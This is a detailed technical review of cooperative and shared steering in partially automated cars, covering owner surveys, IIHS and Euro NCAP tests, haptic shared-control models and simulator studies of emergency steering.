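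That objection is weaker for the scenarios with a pickup in the next lane. When the owners imagined passing the steady pickup without automation, an average of 48 per cent in each pair of makes said they would keep to one side. For the swerving pickup, again without automation, the averages were within about two points of each other. The gap appeared when the automation was on, as one would expect if the system's design caused it. Permission to drive hands-free doesn't explain the hands result either, because each pair contains one hands-free system and one that requires hands on the wheel. In both pickup scenarios, Ford owners were less likely than GM owners to say they would drive with no hands on the wheel, and Nissan owners were less likely than Tesla owners to say so.

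The survey is decent evidence that something about these systems affects what drivers are willing to do, but weaker evidence that the switching-off is responsible. Mueller and colleagues did not measure how hard each system resists the driver's steering, and NHTSA found that Autosteer resists before it switches off. Tesla owners may have learned to leave the wheel alone because it is hard to turn.

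Mueller suggests annoyance as the explanation, and in the IIHS article calls it "a pain to reactivate the system again and again". This is plausible for Tesla, where the driver has to reactivate the system, but less so for GM, where it can come back by itself. Another result also casts some doubt on the explanation. The researchers showed owners in all four groups a video of a car moving gently from one side of its lane to the other and asked how their own system would respond. In each group, most said it would stay on, and only a small minority thought it would switch off completely, which was the right answer for Tesla.

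Drivers who believe their system stays on when they steer can hardly be avoiding the steering wheel because they expect it to switch off. Mueller replies that the influence may be implicit, so that drivers pick up a habit without being able to state the rule behind it. This is possible, since people often adapt to machines they couldn't describe. But the causation could also run the other way, because an owner who never steers with Autosteer on has little chance to find out that steering cancels it. One way to test this would be to check whether the few Tesla owners who knew the rule were the least willing to steer. The published comparisons can't answer the question because they group owners by the system they have, not by what they believe about it.

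### Behavior on the road

Results from studies of real driving are more mixed, but having hands on the wheel does seem to matter. Mueller and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers who already had their hands on the wheel responded sooner and made smaller corrections. They also cite a 2022 study by Larsson and colleagues, in which people who had been driving hands-free were more likely to drift far from the centre of the lane when they had to intervene.

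It is unclear whether cooperative steering keeps drivers' hands on the wheel. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that after a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist, drivers were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. IIHS rates Pilot Assist in the 2022–24 Volvo S90 as good for cooperative steering. If the version in the field study responded in the same way, lane centering that stayed on did not stop these drivers from letting go. The comparison with manual driving can't show whether they would have let go even more with a system that switched off.

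Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel does not fully prevent distraction. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes three groups who drove successive versions of one system, all with this requirement. Drivers in every group still ate, groomed themselves and did other distracting things.

An earlier owner survey supports the same conclusion as the later one and has the same weakness. In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, Super Cruise and Autopilot users were more likely than ProPILOT users to do things that took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. But ProPILOT was the only cooperative system in the comparison, and it requires hands on the wheel.

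None of these studies tests the steering rule by itself. A study that did would need to randomly assign drivers to two versions of the software in the same car, then record their hands and steering torque as they passed real lorries over several weeks.

### The case for switching off

The main argument for switching off is that it avoids mode confusion. When driver and car both steer, there is no clear point at which one takes over from the other. A driver passing the lorry with cooperative steering might relax halfway along, expecting the car to hold its position at the far side of the lane. Some systems would do so, while others would steer back to the middle, towards the lorry. If lane centering instead switches off, with a chime and a change of icon, the driver only has to learn that steering turns it off until they switch it back on.

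Most Tesla and GM owners wrongly believed that their lane centering stayed on when they steered, so the switch-off design had not given them the understanding that is supposed to justify it. Their mistake is also the more dangerous form of mode confusion, because it can leave a car with nobody steering.

The survey did not test whether Tesla owners notice when Autosteer switches off, and an owner who answered a general question wrongly might still notice the chime when it sounds. Nor does the survey show that Ford and Nissan owners understand their cars, because the answers were so similar across the four makes that most people were probably applying the same assumption. Mueller and colleagues suggest that people may expect lane centering to stay on when the driver steers because automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention do.

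Even so, if most people will assume that lane centering stays on when they steer, whatever car they buy, carmakers have a reason to design it that way. The assumption does less harm in a car where it is true.

### Letting the resistance fade

Cooperative steering can still be unpleasant. A system that stays on but resists the driver's steering meets the minimum definition, although Mueller and colleagues call such resistance "obviously noncooperative". Some manufacturers compromise by gradually reducing the assistance, rather than keeping it at full strength or removing it at once.

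Suppose the resistance rises steadily to 2.5 N·m when the wheel is 5 degrees away from the system's target, then falls to 1 N·m by 10 degrees. A resting arm that applies 1.5 N·m turns the wheel about 3 degrees before the resistance stops it. A driver who means to move over pushes past the peak, and the wheel then gets lighter over the next few degrees. Some resistance remains, whereas in the threshold design described earlier it vanished all at once. Lane centering is still on when the driver has passed the lorry.

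The steering resistance has to fade gently. If it drops faster than the driver can ease off, the wheel still turns further than the driver intended, though less violently. According to Mueller and colleagues, fading the resistance is especially helpful when a driver goes from hands-free to hands-on, but nobody yet knows which torque profile best makes the system feel cooperative.

### How safety ratings score it

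IIHS tests cooperative steering on a straight road at the posted limit or, on a test track, at 72 km/h. Under its *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024), the driver steers gently until a front wheel is within 30 centimetres of the lane line, holds the car there for at least five seconds and lets go. Lane centering that stays on throughout is rated good, even if it weakens while the driver steers. If it suspends and returns within three seconds of the driver's last input, it is rated acceptable when the car clearly signals the change and marginal when it doesn't. A system that the driver has to switch on again is rated poor.

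Of the 14 systems IIHS has rated, 11 are good on this test. The other three, GM's Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot and the beta version of Tesla's FSD, are poor. The rating looks harsh for Super Cruise, which can resume steering by itself. It probably rates poorly because the test driver lets go near the lane line, whereas Super Cruise resumes only after the driver has re-centered the car.

The test has little influence on the overall rating. IIHS adds up demerits, and a poor result for steering adds 10, which is just enough to rule out an overall rating of good. Poor driver monitoring adds 30, and missing safety features can add as many as 50. Super Cruise has 46 demerits and is marginal overall. With perfect cooperative steering it would have had 36 and still been marginal. BlueCruise passes the steering test but has 73 demerits and is poor overall. IIHS also doesn't measure torque in this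 test, so a system can get a good rating even if the driver has to work hard to steer.

Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) measures how strongly lane centering resists the driver's steering. Testers steer the car out and back in a four-second wave at 72 km/h, first to within about 15 centimetres of the lane line, as if avoiding a pothole, and then about half a metre over it. They record the peak torque with lane centering on and off. Only the peak counts, so a system gets no credit if its resistance starts high and then fades.

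Euro NCAP awards 25 points for driving collaboration, only 5 of them for steering effort. The other 20 depend on how lane centering responds when the driver steers, and a car can earn them only if the driver needs less than 5 N·m of torque to steer. Lane centering must keep assisting throughout the pothole manoeuvre. It may suspend when the car goes partly over the line and must suspend during a full lane change, but it must resume by itself in both cases. This is stricter than the IIHS test, in which a system that suspends within the lane can still be acceptable.

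The latest published comparison, Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025), predates these rules. The testers praised the Porsche Macan for smoothly balancing its own steering with the driver's, whereas the Tesla Model S resisted the driver and then disengaged. Euro NCAP gave the Porsche 85 per cent and the Tesla 30 per cent for assistance competence, which covers driver engagement as well as the quality of the assistance. Tesla also lost points for the name "Autopilot" and for its marketing, so the gap reflects more than steering.

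The 2026 protocol also links the steering test to the main star rating. A car can earn driver monitoring points towards its stars only if it scores at least half the points in both driving collaboration and driver monitoring. Low steering effort alone earns 5 points out of 25, so a car whose lane centering switches off during the pothole manoeuvre cannot reach half.

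## Experiments with a steering wheel that driver and automation turn together

Ford's and Nissan's cooperative lane centering keeps working while the driver steers. Since the early 2000s, researchers have been testing a fuller version of this idea, in which driver and automation both turn the wheel continuously and how much control each has can change from moment to moment. They call it haptic shared control because the driver's and the automation's inputs reach each other as force on the wheel.

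In *Haptic shared control*, Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) define the term as an arrangement in which the human and the automation both exert forces on a control whose position still directly steers the vehicle. The front wheels therefore turn whenever the steering wheel does. If the automation steers left, the driver's hands move left too, and the driver can stop the car from turning by holding the wheel still.

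Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, compare sharing a steering wheel to two people moving a piece of furniture. Each can tell from the load where the other is heading, and either can take the lead by holding firm. But in a car, the driver and the automation get different information. *Consideration of communication in human–machine interaction for cooperative trajectory planning* (2025) describes a control loop in which the driver feels a torque, while the automation measures the wheel's angle and has to infer from it what the driver was trying to do.

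### Two springs on one wheel

The simplest model of the shared wheel treats both parties as springs. Izadi and Ghasemi (2020), in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, model the driver's arms as a spring that pulls the wheel towards the angle the driver has in mind. The motor imitates a similar spring, which pulls towards the angle the automation has calculated. Each spring pulls harder the further the wheel is from its target. When the wheel is at rest, and leaving out the pull of the tyres, the two torques cancel:

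$$K_H(\theta_H - \theta) + K_A(\theta_A - \theta) = 0$$

Solving for the wheel angle $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{K_H\theta_H + K_A\theta_A}{K_H + K_A}$$

Here $K$ is stiffness, $\theta$ is the target angle, and the subscripts $H$ and $A$ stand for the human and the automation. The wheel settles at the average of the two target angles, weighted by stiffness.

Suppose there is an obstacle in the middle of the road with room on either side. The driver wants to turn the wheel 20 degrees left, while the automation's target is 20 degrees right. If the driver's arms and the motor are equally stiff, the wheel angle is (20 − 20) ÷ 2 = 0. The wheel stays straight and the car hits the obstacle, though the driver or the automation alone would have avoided it. If the driver's arms are three times as stiff as the motor, the angle is (3 × 20 − 20) ÷ 4, or 10 degrees left.

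Drivers can stiffen their arms by gripping harder and tensing opposing muscles at the same time. They can also relax and let the wheel move, or actively give way, adding to the motor's push. Abbink and colleagues argue that the driver always stays in control if designers keep the motor's force below what a person can produce.

Stiffening the arms is different from pushing harder. Suppose the motor has a stiffness of 0.1 N·m per degree and a target of 20 degrees right. A tense driver whose arms are nine times as stiff as the motor, and whose target is 20 degrees left, turns the wheel 16 degrees left. A looser driver, whose arms are only as stiff as the motor, must aim for 52 degrees left to reach the same angle. Both apply 3.6 N·m, so a torque sensor gives the same reading. If the automation then stops applying torque, the tense driver's wheel turns another 4 degrees left, and the looser driver's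 turns another 36.

### Three ways to set the stiffness

Designers can keep the stiffness of the steering guidance constant. In an early experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie, which Abbink and colleagues review, a virtual spring pulled the steering wheel towards the angle that would follow the lane. Drivers kept to the lane at least 30 per cent better, and the visual demand of driving fell by about 29 per cent. But when drivers had to steer around objects in the car's path, they worked harder and hit more objects with the guidance than without it, because the spring pulled them towards the objects.

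A fixed spring's force does not depend on what the driver intends, so it involves no estimate of intention that could be wrong. But it resists a deliberate swerve exactly as much as a drift caused by inattention. A softer spring makes the swerve easier but gives less support when attention lapses. Most designers seem to have chosen the stiffness by trial and error.

Abbink's colleagues at Delft University of Technology instead varied the wheel's stiffness with the danger. Their lane-keeping system estimated the car's sideways error 0.7 seconds ahead and stiffened the wheel as the car neared the edge of the lane. Drivers kept to the lane better and steered less, but they sometimes steered against the system because they preferred a different path. With such a system, a driver who moves to the edge of the lane to give a cyclist more room meets the strongest resistance there.

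The stiffness can also depend on the driver. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a 2015 design by Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama that adjusts shared steering according to whether the driver and system are cooperating. *Effect of Fixed and sEMG-Based Adaptive Shared Steering Control* (2021) concerns a version for distracted drivers that measures muscle activity through electrodes on the skin (surface electromyography, or sEMG).

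Izadi and Ghasemi's controller predicts a short time ahead and chooses the motor stiffness that minimises a weighted sum of the gap between the wheel and the driver's target, the gap between the wheel and the automation's target, and the torque between driver and automation. They tested it only in computer simulations, without human drivers. When the driver was supposed to take over, the motor softened and the disagreement shrank. When the driver's steering was too weak to avoid an obstacle, the motor stiffened and steered the car around it.

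However, the simulation takes the driver's target and arm stiffness as known. A car has to estimate them, and the tense and the looser driver in the example above produce the same angle and torque. Muscle sensors might tell the two apart, but they would not show whether a driver is tense from fright or from a firm decision to go left. If the motor softens whenever the arms stiffen, a driver who freezes with the wheel straight gains control just when the car needs to turn. If it stiffens whenever the driver's steering looks inadequate, it can overpower a driver who has seen something the sensors missed.

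Game-theoretic controllers model the driver as a second player who has goals and responds to what the automation does. Each player tries to minimize some quantity, typically a mixture of distance from the wanted path and steering effort. The controller searches for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of steering inputs where neither player could do better by changing only their own input.

A toy version shows how close this is to the two springs. Let the wheel angle be the sum of the two players' efforts, $\theta = u_H + u_A$, in suitable units. Each player $i$ chooses an effort $u_i$ to minimise

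$$q_i(\theta_i - \theta)^2 + u_i^2$$

where $q_i$ is how much that player values reaching the target. Setting the derivative to zero gives $u_i = q_i(\theta_i - \theta)$, which is the equation of a spring with stiffness $q_i$. With equal weights and targets 20 degrees to either side, the equilibrium is again straight ahead, into the obstacle. Adding a large cost for a collision would create two good equilibria, one on each side. Driver and automation would still have to settle on the same one, like two people who meet in a narrow corridor.

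A game-theoretic controller can allow for the driver's response in advance, but it needs a good estimate of the driver's goals. In the toy game, suppose the automation's weight is 1 and the controller assumes a determined driver, with a weight of 3. It predicts a hard push to the left, so it applies an effort of 28 to the right. If the driver is relaxed and applies no effort, the wheel turns 28 degrees right, 8 degrees past the automation's target. A real controller would measure the error and correct it, but the driver would still feel the lurch.

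Changing the automation's target may work better than adjusting its stiffness. In another Delft design, the system monitors the surroundings and the driver's force, and moves its target to the next lane once the driver pushes hard enough. Abbink and colleagues compare the feeling to pushing the car over a hill, which is lower when the indicator is on. Drivers could change lanes comfortably and still benefited from lane-keeping support. But misreading the driver is more serious here than when the system only lowers its stiffness, because after an accidental push it would help the car into the next lane.

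### The Michigan simulator experiment

Bhardwaj and colleagues, most of them at the University of Michigan, compared three ways of dividing authority in a simple driving simulator with a motorised steering wheel. The participants were ten men and one woman aged 23 to 40. They steered a simulated military vehicle along an 850-metre road but did not control its speed, which stayed at 36 km/h.

Each run had ten obstacles on the centreline, which came into view 40 metres ahead, or about four seconds before the vehicle reached them. The researchers hid two from the driver and a different two from the automation. Participants knew this, but not which obstacles were hidden. Every obstacle was therefore detectable by at least one of the two, and a perfect team would have hit none.

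In the scheme the researchers called Autopilot (unrelated to Tesla's product), the automation steered until the driver pressed a button on the wheel. The driver then steered until pressing it again. In Active Safety, the driver steered and the automation took over when it predicted a collision. In haptic shared control, both steered throughout. Every participant drove with each scheme three times, in random order.

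| Scheme | Hits, obstacle visible to both | Hits, hidden from the driver | Hits, hidden from the automation | All hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Safety | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 22 of 330 |
| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 6 of 330 |
| Autopilot | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 10 of 330 |

When steering alone, drivers and automation hit every obstacle hidden from them, or 20 per cent of the total. All three schemes did much better.

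The ranking of the three schemes is less certain. Overall, the scheme had no statistically significant effect on the number of hits (p = 0.398). The scheme mattered only when the obstacle was hidden from the driver, and in those cases Active Safety did clearly worse than the other two. Shared control and Autopilot differed by four hits in 330 obstacles each, which could easily be chance.

Bhardwaj and colleagues nevertheless conclude that shared control gave the best overall team performance, partly because of how drivers went around the obstacles they avoided. With shared control, the vehicle was typically 2.48 metres from the centreline during the manoeuvre, compared with 2.63 under Autopilot, and began to move aside 11.25 metres before the obstacle rather than 10.39. Both differences are only just statistically significant (p = 0.049 and 0.047). At 36 km/h, the earlier start amounts to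 less than a tenth of a second.

Under Active Safety, when the motor began to steer around an obstacle that participants could not see, they were often unwilling to give up the wheel, and their resistance made the vehicle hit the obstacle. This happened even though the motor was stiffer than in the other two schemes. In shared control, a softer motor avoided more of the hidden obstacles, presumably because drivers were used to the wheel moving under their hands and let it turn. The motor's authority therefore depends on both its stiffness and what the driver expects.

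Working together also caused some collisions. Neither the drivers nor the automation hit a visible obstacle when steering alone, but the teams hit nine that were visible to both. Only one of these collisions happened under shared control, so the deadlock in the two-spring example seems to have been rare. One likely reason is that the automation replanned its path every 0.3 seconds, starting from the current steering angle. If the driver had already begun to turn left, the automation's next plan would tend to go left too.

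Participants knew that each party would miss one obstacle in five, and each run lasted about 90 seconds. A driver who has used lane centering for months without a failure is likely to be much less ready for one. Under the Autopilot scheme, participants also had to press a button to take over, whereas drivers of production cars can usually take over by steering. When only the driver could see the obstacle, vehicles under Autopilot began to move aside 8.3 metres before it, compared with 9.7 metres under shared control. The button press may have caused some of that delay.

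### JTEKT and EPFL's collaborative steering

JTEKT, a Japanese steering-system manufacturer, has tested shared steering in real cars, partly with EPFL, a Swiss technical university. Its Pairdriver system is the controller described earlier that adds the driver's intended steering angle to the automation's. This solves a problem with the two-spring design, where the same stiffness determines how firmly the motor resists both a crosswind and the driver.

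According to Shoji and colleagues, Pairdriver works out the intended angle by applying the measured torque to a model of the steering, which a virtual spring holds at the automation's target. A separate, stiff control loop turns the real steering. Leaving out damping and power assistance, the driver's torque at rest is $K_V(\theta - \theta_A)$, where $K_V$ is the stiffness of the virtual spring. The wheel therefore settles at

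$$\theta = \frac{K_H\theta_H + K_V\theta_A}{K_H + K_V}$$

This is the two-spring formula with a virtual spring in place of the motor's. Engineers can make the virtual spring soft for the driver while the real control loop stays stiff against wind and bumps.

Shoji and colleagues write that shared control involves no conflict even when the driver applies a lot of torque. This is true of the two control loops, which no longer work against each other. But driver and automation can still have opposite plans. If they aim 20 degrees to opposite sides with equal stiffness, Pairdriver's wheel also stays straight. When the driver lets go, the spring takes the car back to the automation's path. That helps if the driver's hands slip, but it could be dangerous if the path leads through roadworks the driver was avoiding. Shoji and colleagues leave it to the car's route planning to make the return safe.

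The later work with EPFL addresses part of this problem. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving*, a summary by the system's developers, describes three functions. "Interaction" lets both parties steer, "arbitration" sets how the automation responds, and "inclusion" adapts the automation's planned path to the driver's intention. If the plan moves towards what the driver is doing, the automation should pull against the driver less. But the developers leave out the hardest part of the problem. They assume that something else has already decided, from the traffic and the driver's condition, whether the automation should collaborate or compete with the driver. They report that several drivers tried the system in a real car and steered smoothly with less effort, but their summary contains no measurements.

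Fuchs and colleagues report a road experiment at JTEKT in which six experienced drivers, aged 31 to 60, drove a test car at 50 km/h along a straight kilometre of two-lane road. They used manual steering, conventional lane centering and a new "proactive" version, driving three times in each mode and always keeping their hands on the wheel. The proactive version helps only while the driver applies torque, and stops when the car is well centered and the driver applies none.

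Fuchs and colleagues argue that a controller like Pairdriver follows the lane too well for a Level 2 car, because drivers would come to trust it more than they should. Their design therefore withdraws support when the driver does nothing, which they hope will remove the temptation to let go of the wheel.

Drivers put less mechanical power into the wheel with proactive centering than in manual driving, but more than with conventional centering, which needed almost no input. Accuracy in following the lane was also between that of manual driving and conventional centering. Fuchs and colleagues conclude that proactive centering reduces the driver's workload and keeps drivers more engaged than conventional centering does.

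The second conclusion is weak. A system that helps only when the driver applies torque will almost inevitably record more driver activity than one that needs no torque. Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge that engagement is broader than physical input, yet they suggest that such steering might make driver monitoring unnecessary. A driver can turn a wheel while looking at a phone, and the experiment included neither a distracting task nor an automation failure, so it cannot support that suggestion.

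They also tested an assisted lane change, in which the wheel first resists the driver, then guides the driver across once the car is more than 20 centimetres from its planned path. They warn that drivers might mistake strong initial resistance for a refusal to change lanes. The driver and the automation can therefore each misread the other, because a torque meant to check the driver's commitment feels the same as one meant to prevent a collision.

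### Sharing control or trading it

The main alternative to sharing control is trading it, where driver and automation do the same task at different times. Drivers trade control of speed with adaptive cruise control, and control of steering with lane centering that switches off when they steer. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) present a debate about the two approaches that they held in front of students over about ten years. Abbink argues for sharing, de Winter argues for trading, and Petermeijer looks for common ground.

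Abbink argues mainly that a driver who has to catch the automation's mistakes should not be left with nothing to do until one happens. He cites a simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues in which the sensors failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers who shared control stayed on the road, while all those who had handed control to the automation ran off. Holding the wheel also lets drivers feel what the automation is about to do, so they should learn its limits sooner.

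De Winter replies that a total sensor failure just before a bend is rare and about the worst case imaginable. In ordinary driving, he finds the benefits of shared steering small. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road were on average 7.4 centimetres from the lane centre with shared steering and 8.7 without it, but they also drove faster with it, at 113.3 km/h compared with 105.7. Staying 1.3 centimetres closer to the centre does not make up for about 15 per cent more energy in a crash. However, the drivers did not speed up when the guidance weakened above a set speed.

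The comparison with manual driving also misses part of Abbink's argument, which is about failures. Automation already keeps a car centered well on a clear road, so that task is a poor test of the advantage of having a driver involved. Studies need to show that shared control helps when the automation is wrong. The evidence for those situations comes mostly from simulators, where failures are far more frequent than on the road.

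De Winter also objects to the constant small conflicts. No system can predict a driver's intentions perfectly, so the wheel will sometimes tug the wrong way. He cites a study of cars on the market in which drivers trusted lane keeping assist less than adaptive cruise control or warning systems, partly because it was uncomfortable. Drivers who find the tugging annoying may switch the system off and lose its benefits. The force can also be too faint to feel, particularly when the driver is already following the planned path. The driver then cannot tell from the wheel whether the system is on, so shared control can cause mode confusion as well.

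Drivers may also experience after-effects when they go back to driving without guidance. Studies of learning have found that physically guiding a person's movements does not help them learn a skill and may hinder learning. De Winter suggests that shared steering could erode driving skill even more than traded control, because drivers would keep switching between wheels that feel different. This is a guess, because neither he nor the other side has long-term driving data. Abbink and colleagues had already listed overreliance and skill retention among the questions that researchers had barely tested.

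Trading control can also make responsibility clearer. If only one party steers at a time, a log of the handovers shows who was steering when a crash happened. With a shared wheel, the angle results from both inputs, and an investigator would have to estimate what each contributed. But knowing who was steering does not settle who was at fault. Abbink cites a study in which people mostly blamed the driver, rather than the manufacturer or the lawmakers, for a crash after a sudden automation failure. He describes holding drivers legally responsible for such failures as moral scapegoating. He accepts that trading is the better choice once manufacturers take responsibility for what the automation does.

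Petermeijer points to one of the few experiments that compared traded and shared control in a real car with the same steering algorithm. On a test track, the car's planned path led uncomfortably close to a parked car. Drivers with traded control switched the automation off when they took over. With shared control, they could correct the path while the automation stayed on, but had to push against the wheel. They preferred shared control. The experiment shows only what drivers preferred in one situation, but partial automation often needs correcting in situations of this kind.

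His proposed compromise depends on how complex the environment is and how much warning the driver gets. Trading control works if the automation can cope with the road and warns the driver well before it reaches its limits, but if it may fail without warning, the driver should already be steering. De Winter and colleagues illustrate this with curves of expected performance that they call hypothetical.

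Level 2 driving on a motorway does not fit neatly into this scheme. The simple road favours trading, but it seems more important that the driver is not guaranteed a warning before something goes wrong. A Level 3 system, which lets the driver look away from the road, can give the driver ten seconds to take over, as Mercedes-Benz's does. A Level 2 driver may have to correct the steering at once. That is a good reason to keep the driver's hands involved, but it does not show that a continuous pull on the wheel also keeps the driver's mind on the road. Petermeijer himself warns that drivers may keep their hands on the wheel while thinking about something else.

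### The first production car

JTEKT continues to present Pairdriver as a general solution for assisted and automated driving. According to *Outlook for Steering Technology in a Period of Major Changes in Mobility* (Naito, 2025), Pairdriver is meant to combine accurate lane following with easy intervention, and JTEKT plans to customise the feedback torque for each driver.

The first mass-produced car to use shared steering, Toyota's new RAV4, uses it only during emergency avoidance manoeuvres, according to JTEKT's *Pairdriver Contributes to Enhanced Safety in Toyota's New RAV4* (2025). The RAV4 does not use it for everyday lane centering, where it might keep drivers involved. In an emergency, the driver has little time to learn from the torque what the car is doing, and may grip the wheel as the Michigan participants did.

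## Automatic emergency steering against a driver's grip

Shared steering is hardest for the RAV4's emergency function, which has to turn the wheel sharply and without notice, against the hands of a driver who may not yet have seen the obstacle. Conflicts between a driver and a lane-centering system involve small forces and can usually be resolved over several seconds, but an evasive manoeuvre lasts only a second or two.

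Steering is worth the trouble because it can still work when it is too late to brake. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed $v$ and its tyres allow an acceleration $a$ in any direction. To stop in time, or to move a distance $y$ sideways, the car has to begin at least this long before impact:

$$t_{brake} = \frac{v}{2a}, \qquad t_{steer} = \sqrt{\frac{2y}{a}}$$

With $a$ at 8 metres per second squared, a car at 100 km/h has to start braking 1.74 seconds before impact. It can start a 1.85-metre sidestep as late as 0.68 seconds before. At 50 km/h the braking time halves to 0.87 seconds and the steering time stays the same, so most of the advantage is gone. (The formulas ignore the time the tyres need to build up force, and the need to straighten the car afterwards.)

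Drivers seldom use this advantage. Schneider's (2017) dissertation on how drivers react to automatic steering, *Einfluss der haptischen Rückmeldung am Lenkrad auf das Fahrerverhalten*, reviews half a century of studies in which drivers mostly braked, even where swerving might have been better. They may not think of swerving, or may prefer a milder crash in their own lane to the risk of a different one. A system that steers for these drivers conflicts with what they are already doing.

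### The arms react first

Fricke, Griesche and colleagues (2015), in *Driver behavior following an automatic steering intervention*, put 40 people in a driving simulator and presented them with a collision they could not avoid by themselves. A collision mitigation system then turned the wheel. In this first drive, 90 per cent of the drivers held the wheel firmly or steered against the system, according to Schneider's account of the results. About half of all participants braked. Very few realised afterwards that the system had steered.

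Before the second drive, the researchers told participants to hold the wheel loosely, and the share who resisted fell to 45 per cent. Fricke and colleagues see some promise in instructing drivers shortly before an intervention, but Schneider objects that the instruction coincided with the second exposure, so it is unclear which helped.

Drivers begin to resist within a fraction of a second. In experiments that Schneider reviews, researchers suddenly applied a torque to the wheel while people drove straight ahead. The wheel began to move differently from a free wheel after 80 to 120 milliseconds, and by about 200 milliseconds the drivers were turning it back. When the torque built up slowly, they reacted about a tenth of a second later. Purucker, Neukum and Schneider (2015), in *Comparison of Steering Interventions in Time-critical Scenarios*, found that drivers damped evasive steering between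 200 and 600 milliseconds after it began, which is much of the time available for a last-second swerve.

Fricke and colleagues liken the reaction to an automatic steering reflex, but it may not be a strict reflex, which shouldn't depend on the task. Schneider cites a comparison by Neukum and colleagues in which people who only had to hold the wheel at zero moved it back more slowly than people who also had to keep a car on course. Schneider proposes that the driver's arms counter an unexpected torque as a disturbance to whatever the driver was trying to do, and keep correcting it until the driver has seen what is happening and changed the goal. Seven experiments supported the importance of these fast corrections.

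On this account, a driver's resistance in the first half second is almost no evidence of whether they object to the manoeuvre. Bräuchle and colleagues, whose work Schneider also describes, wrote an algorithm to tell from the driver's steering whether an intervention was false. It could not begin to do so until 0.5 seconds had passed, and needed 0.7 seconds to decide. Methods from ordinary shared steering are no faster. *Intention-Based Lane Changing and Lane Keeping Haptic Guidance Steering System* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that gradually reduces its torque when it conflicts with the driver, but it assesses the conflict over one second.

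### Coupled or decoupled, soft or stiff

*The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways designers can weaken the driver's resistance. The first is to decouple the driver's wheel from the road wheels during the manoeuvre, so that the car ignores whatever the driver does with it. The second is to raise the automation's impedance, which is how stiffly it holds its course and in this study was the stiffness of its spring.

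The soft setting was 5.96 N·m per radian and the stiff one 18.46, or about 0.10 and 0.32 N·m per degree. If the automation's target is 30 degrees to the left and a startled driver keeps the wheel straight, the driver has to resist 3.1 N·m at the soft setting and 9.7 N·m at the stiff one. On a wheel 38 centimetres across, those torques equal the pull of 1.7 and 5.2 kilograms hanging from the rim.

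The 48 participants, aged 20 to 30, drove a simulator in three groups of 16. One group had the soft setting, another had the stiff setting, and the third had a decoupled wheel that moved with the automation at the soft stiffness, so that drivers could feel the manoeuvre without influencing it. The car held a steady 60 km/h. Without warning, a pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle came from the right and stopped in the middle of the lane, about 17 metres or one second ahead. The automation steered left around it and returned to the lane, and the driver then pressed a button to take over again.

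The researchers told participants that the automation would always help, and it did so for two practice obstacles and eight more. It failed on the tenth and last formal drive. For half of each group, it did nothing when an obstacle appeared, and for the other half, it steered into oncoming traffic although the driver's own lane was clear.

| Scheme | Collisions when the automation worked | Collisions when it did nothing | Collisions when it steered into traffic |
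|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled, soft | 29 of 128 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Coupled, stiff | 6 of 128 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Decoupled | 0 of 128 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

When the automation worked, each increase in its authority reduced collisions. When it steered into traffic, the soft setting was clearly the best. When it did nothing, the differences also favoured the soft setting but were not statistically significant (p = 0.147). However, some drivers in the decoupled group said they had relied on the automation and reacted late or not at all.

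Bhardwaj and colleagues interpret this as a tradeoff, because a stiff system suppresses the driver's justified resistance as well as startled resistance. Drivers in the stiff group reported recognising the false manoeuvre but being unable to overpower it in time. An obstacle in the lane gives the driver a reason to watch the automation, whereas a swerve on a clear road comes as a complete surprise, and the driver then has to push harder as well as react.

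The cars also swung out further with a coupled wheel, reaching 4.12 metres from the lane centre with the stiff setting and 4.08 with the soft one, compared with 3.70 when decoupled. A few cars in the stiff group went beyond the edge of the road. The researchers suspect that these drivers resisted the wheel at first, then saw the obstacle and let go. This resembles the jump at the override threshold, except that the driver's resistance suddenly disappears instead of the automation's.

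The experiment is weaker evidence for the soft setting than it seems. Drivers with that setting hit 23 per cent of the obstacles when the automation worked and 25 per cent when it did nothing. Eight obstacles are far too few for a proper comparison, but there is no sign that the soft automation prevented any collisions. The 128 obstacles per group also came from only 16 people, and the researchers allowed for repeated measurements of the same person in analysing the car's path but apparently not the collisions, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the p-values suggest. All the participants expected both obstacles and help, so drivers on the road might well resist more.

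For future systems, Bhardwaj and colleagues propose making the stiffness high when the automation's confidence in the emergency is high, and low when it is low. This would help with doubtful detections, but not when the software classifies a shadow or a bridge as a stopped lorry with high confidence. If a car swerves only when confidence is fairly high, most of its mistaken swerves will be of this second kind.

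### Three German studies

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) had encountered the same problem some years earlier. *Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance*, by Hesse, Schieben and colleagues, describes two simulator studies and one with a real car on a test track. In each study, the obstacle appeared too late for drivers to avoid it by braking alone, and every driver without automatic steering hit it. When the system steered unnecessarily, the researchers counted a driver as having kept control if the car moved less than 0.85 metres sideways.

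| Study | Intervention | Collisions avoided | False interventions controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, 100 km/h | Torque up to 9.9 N·m, coupled | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Same | Same, after two tugs on the wheel | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Same | Same, after a beep | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Test track, 50 km/h (false: 30 km/h) | Torque, coupled | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Same | Decoupled for at least 0.5 seconds | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
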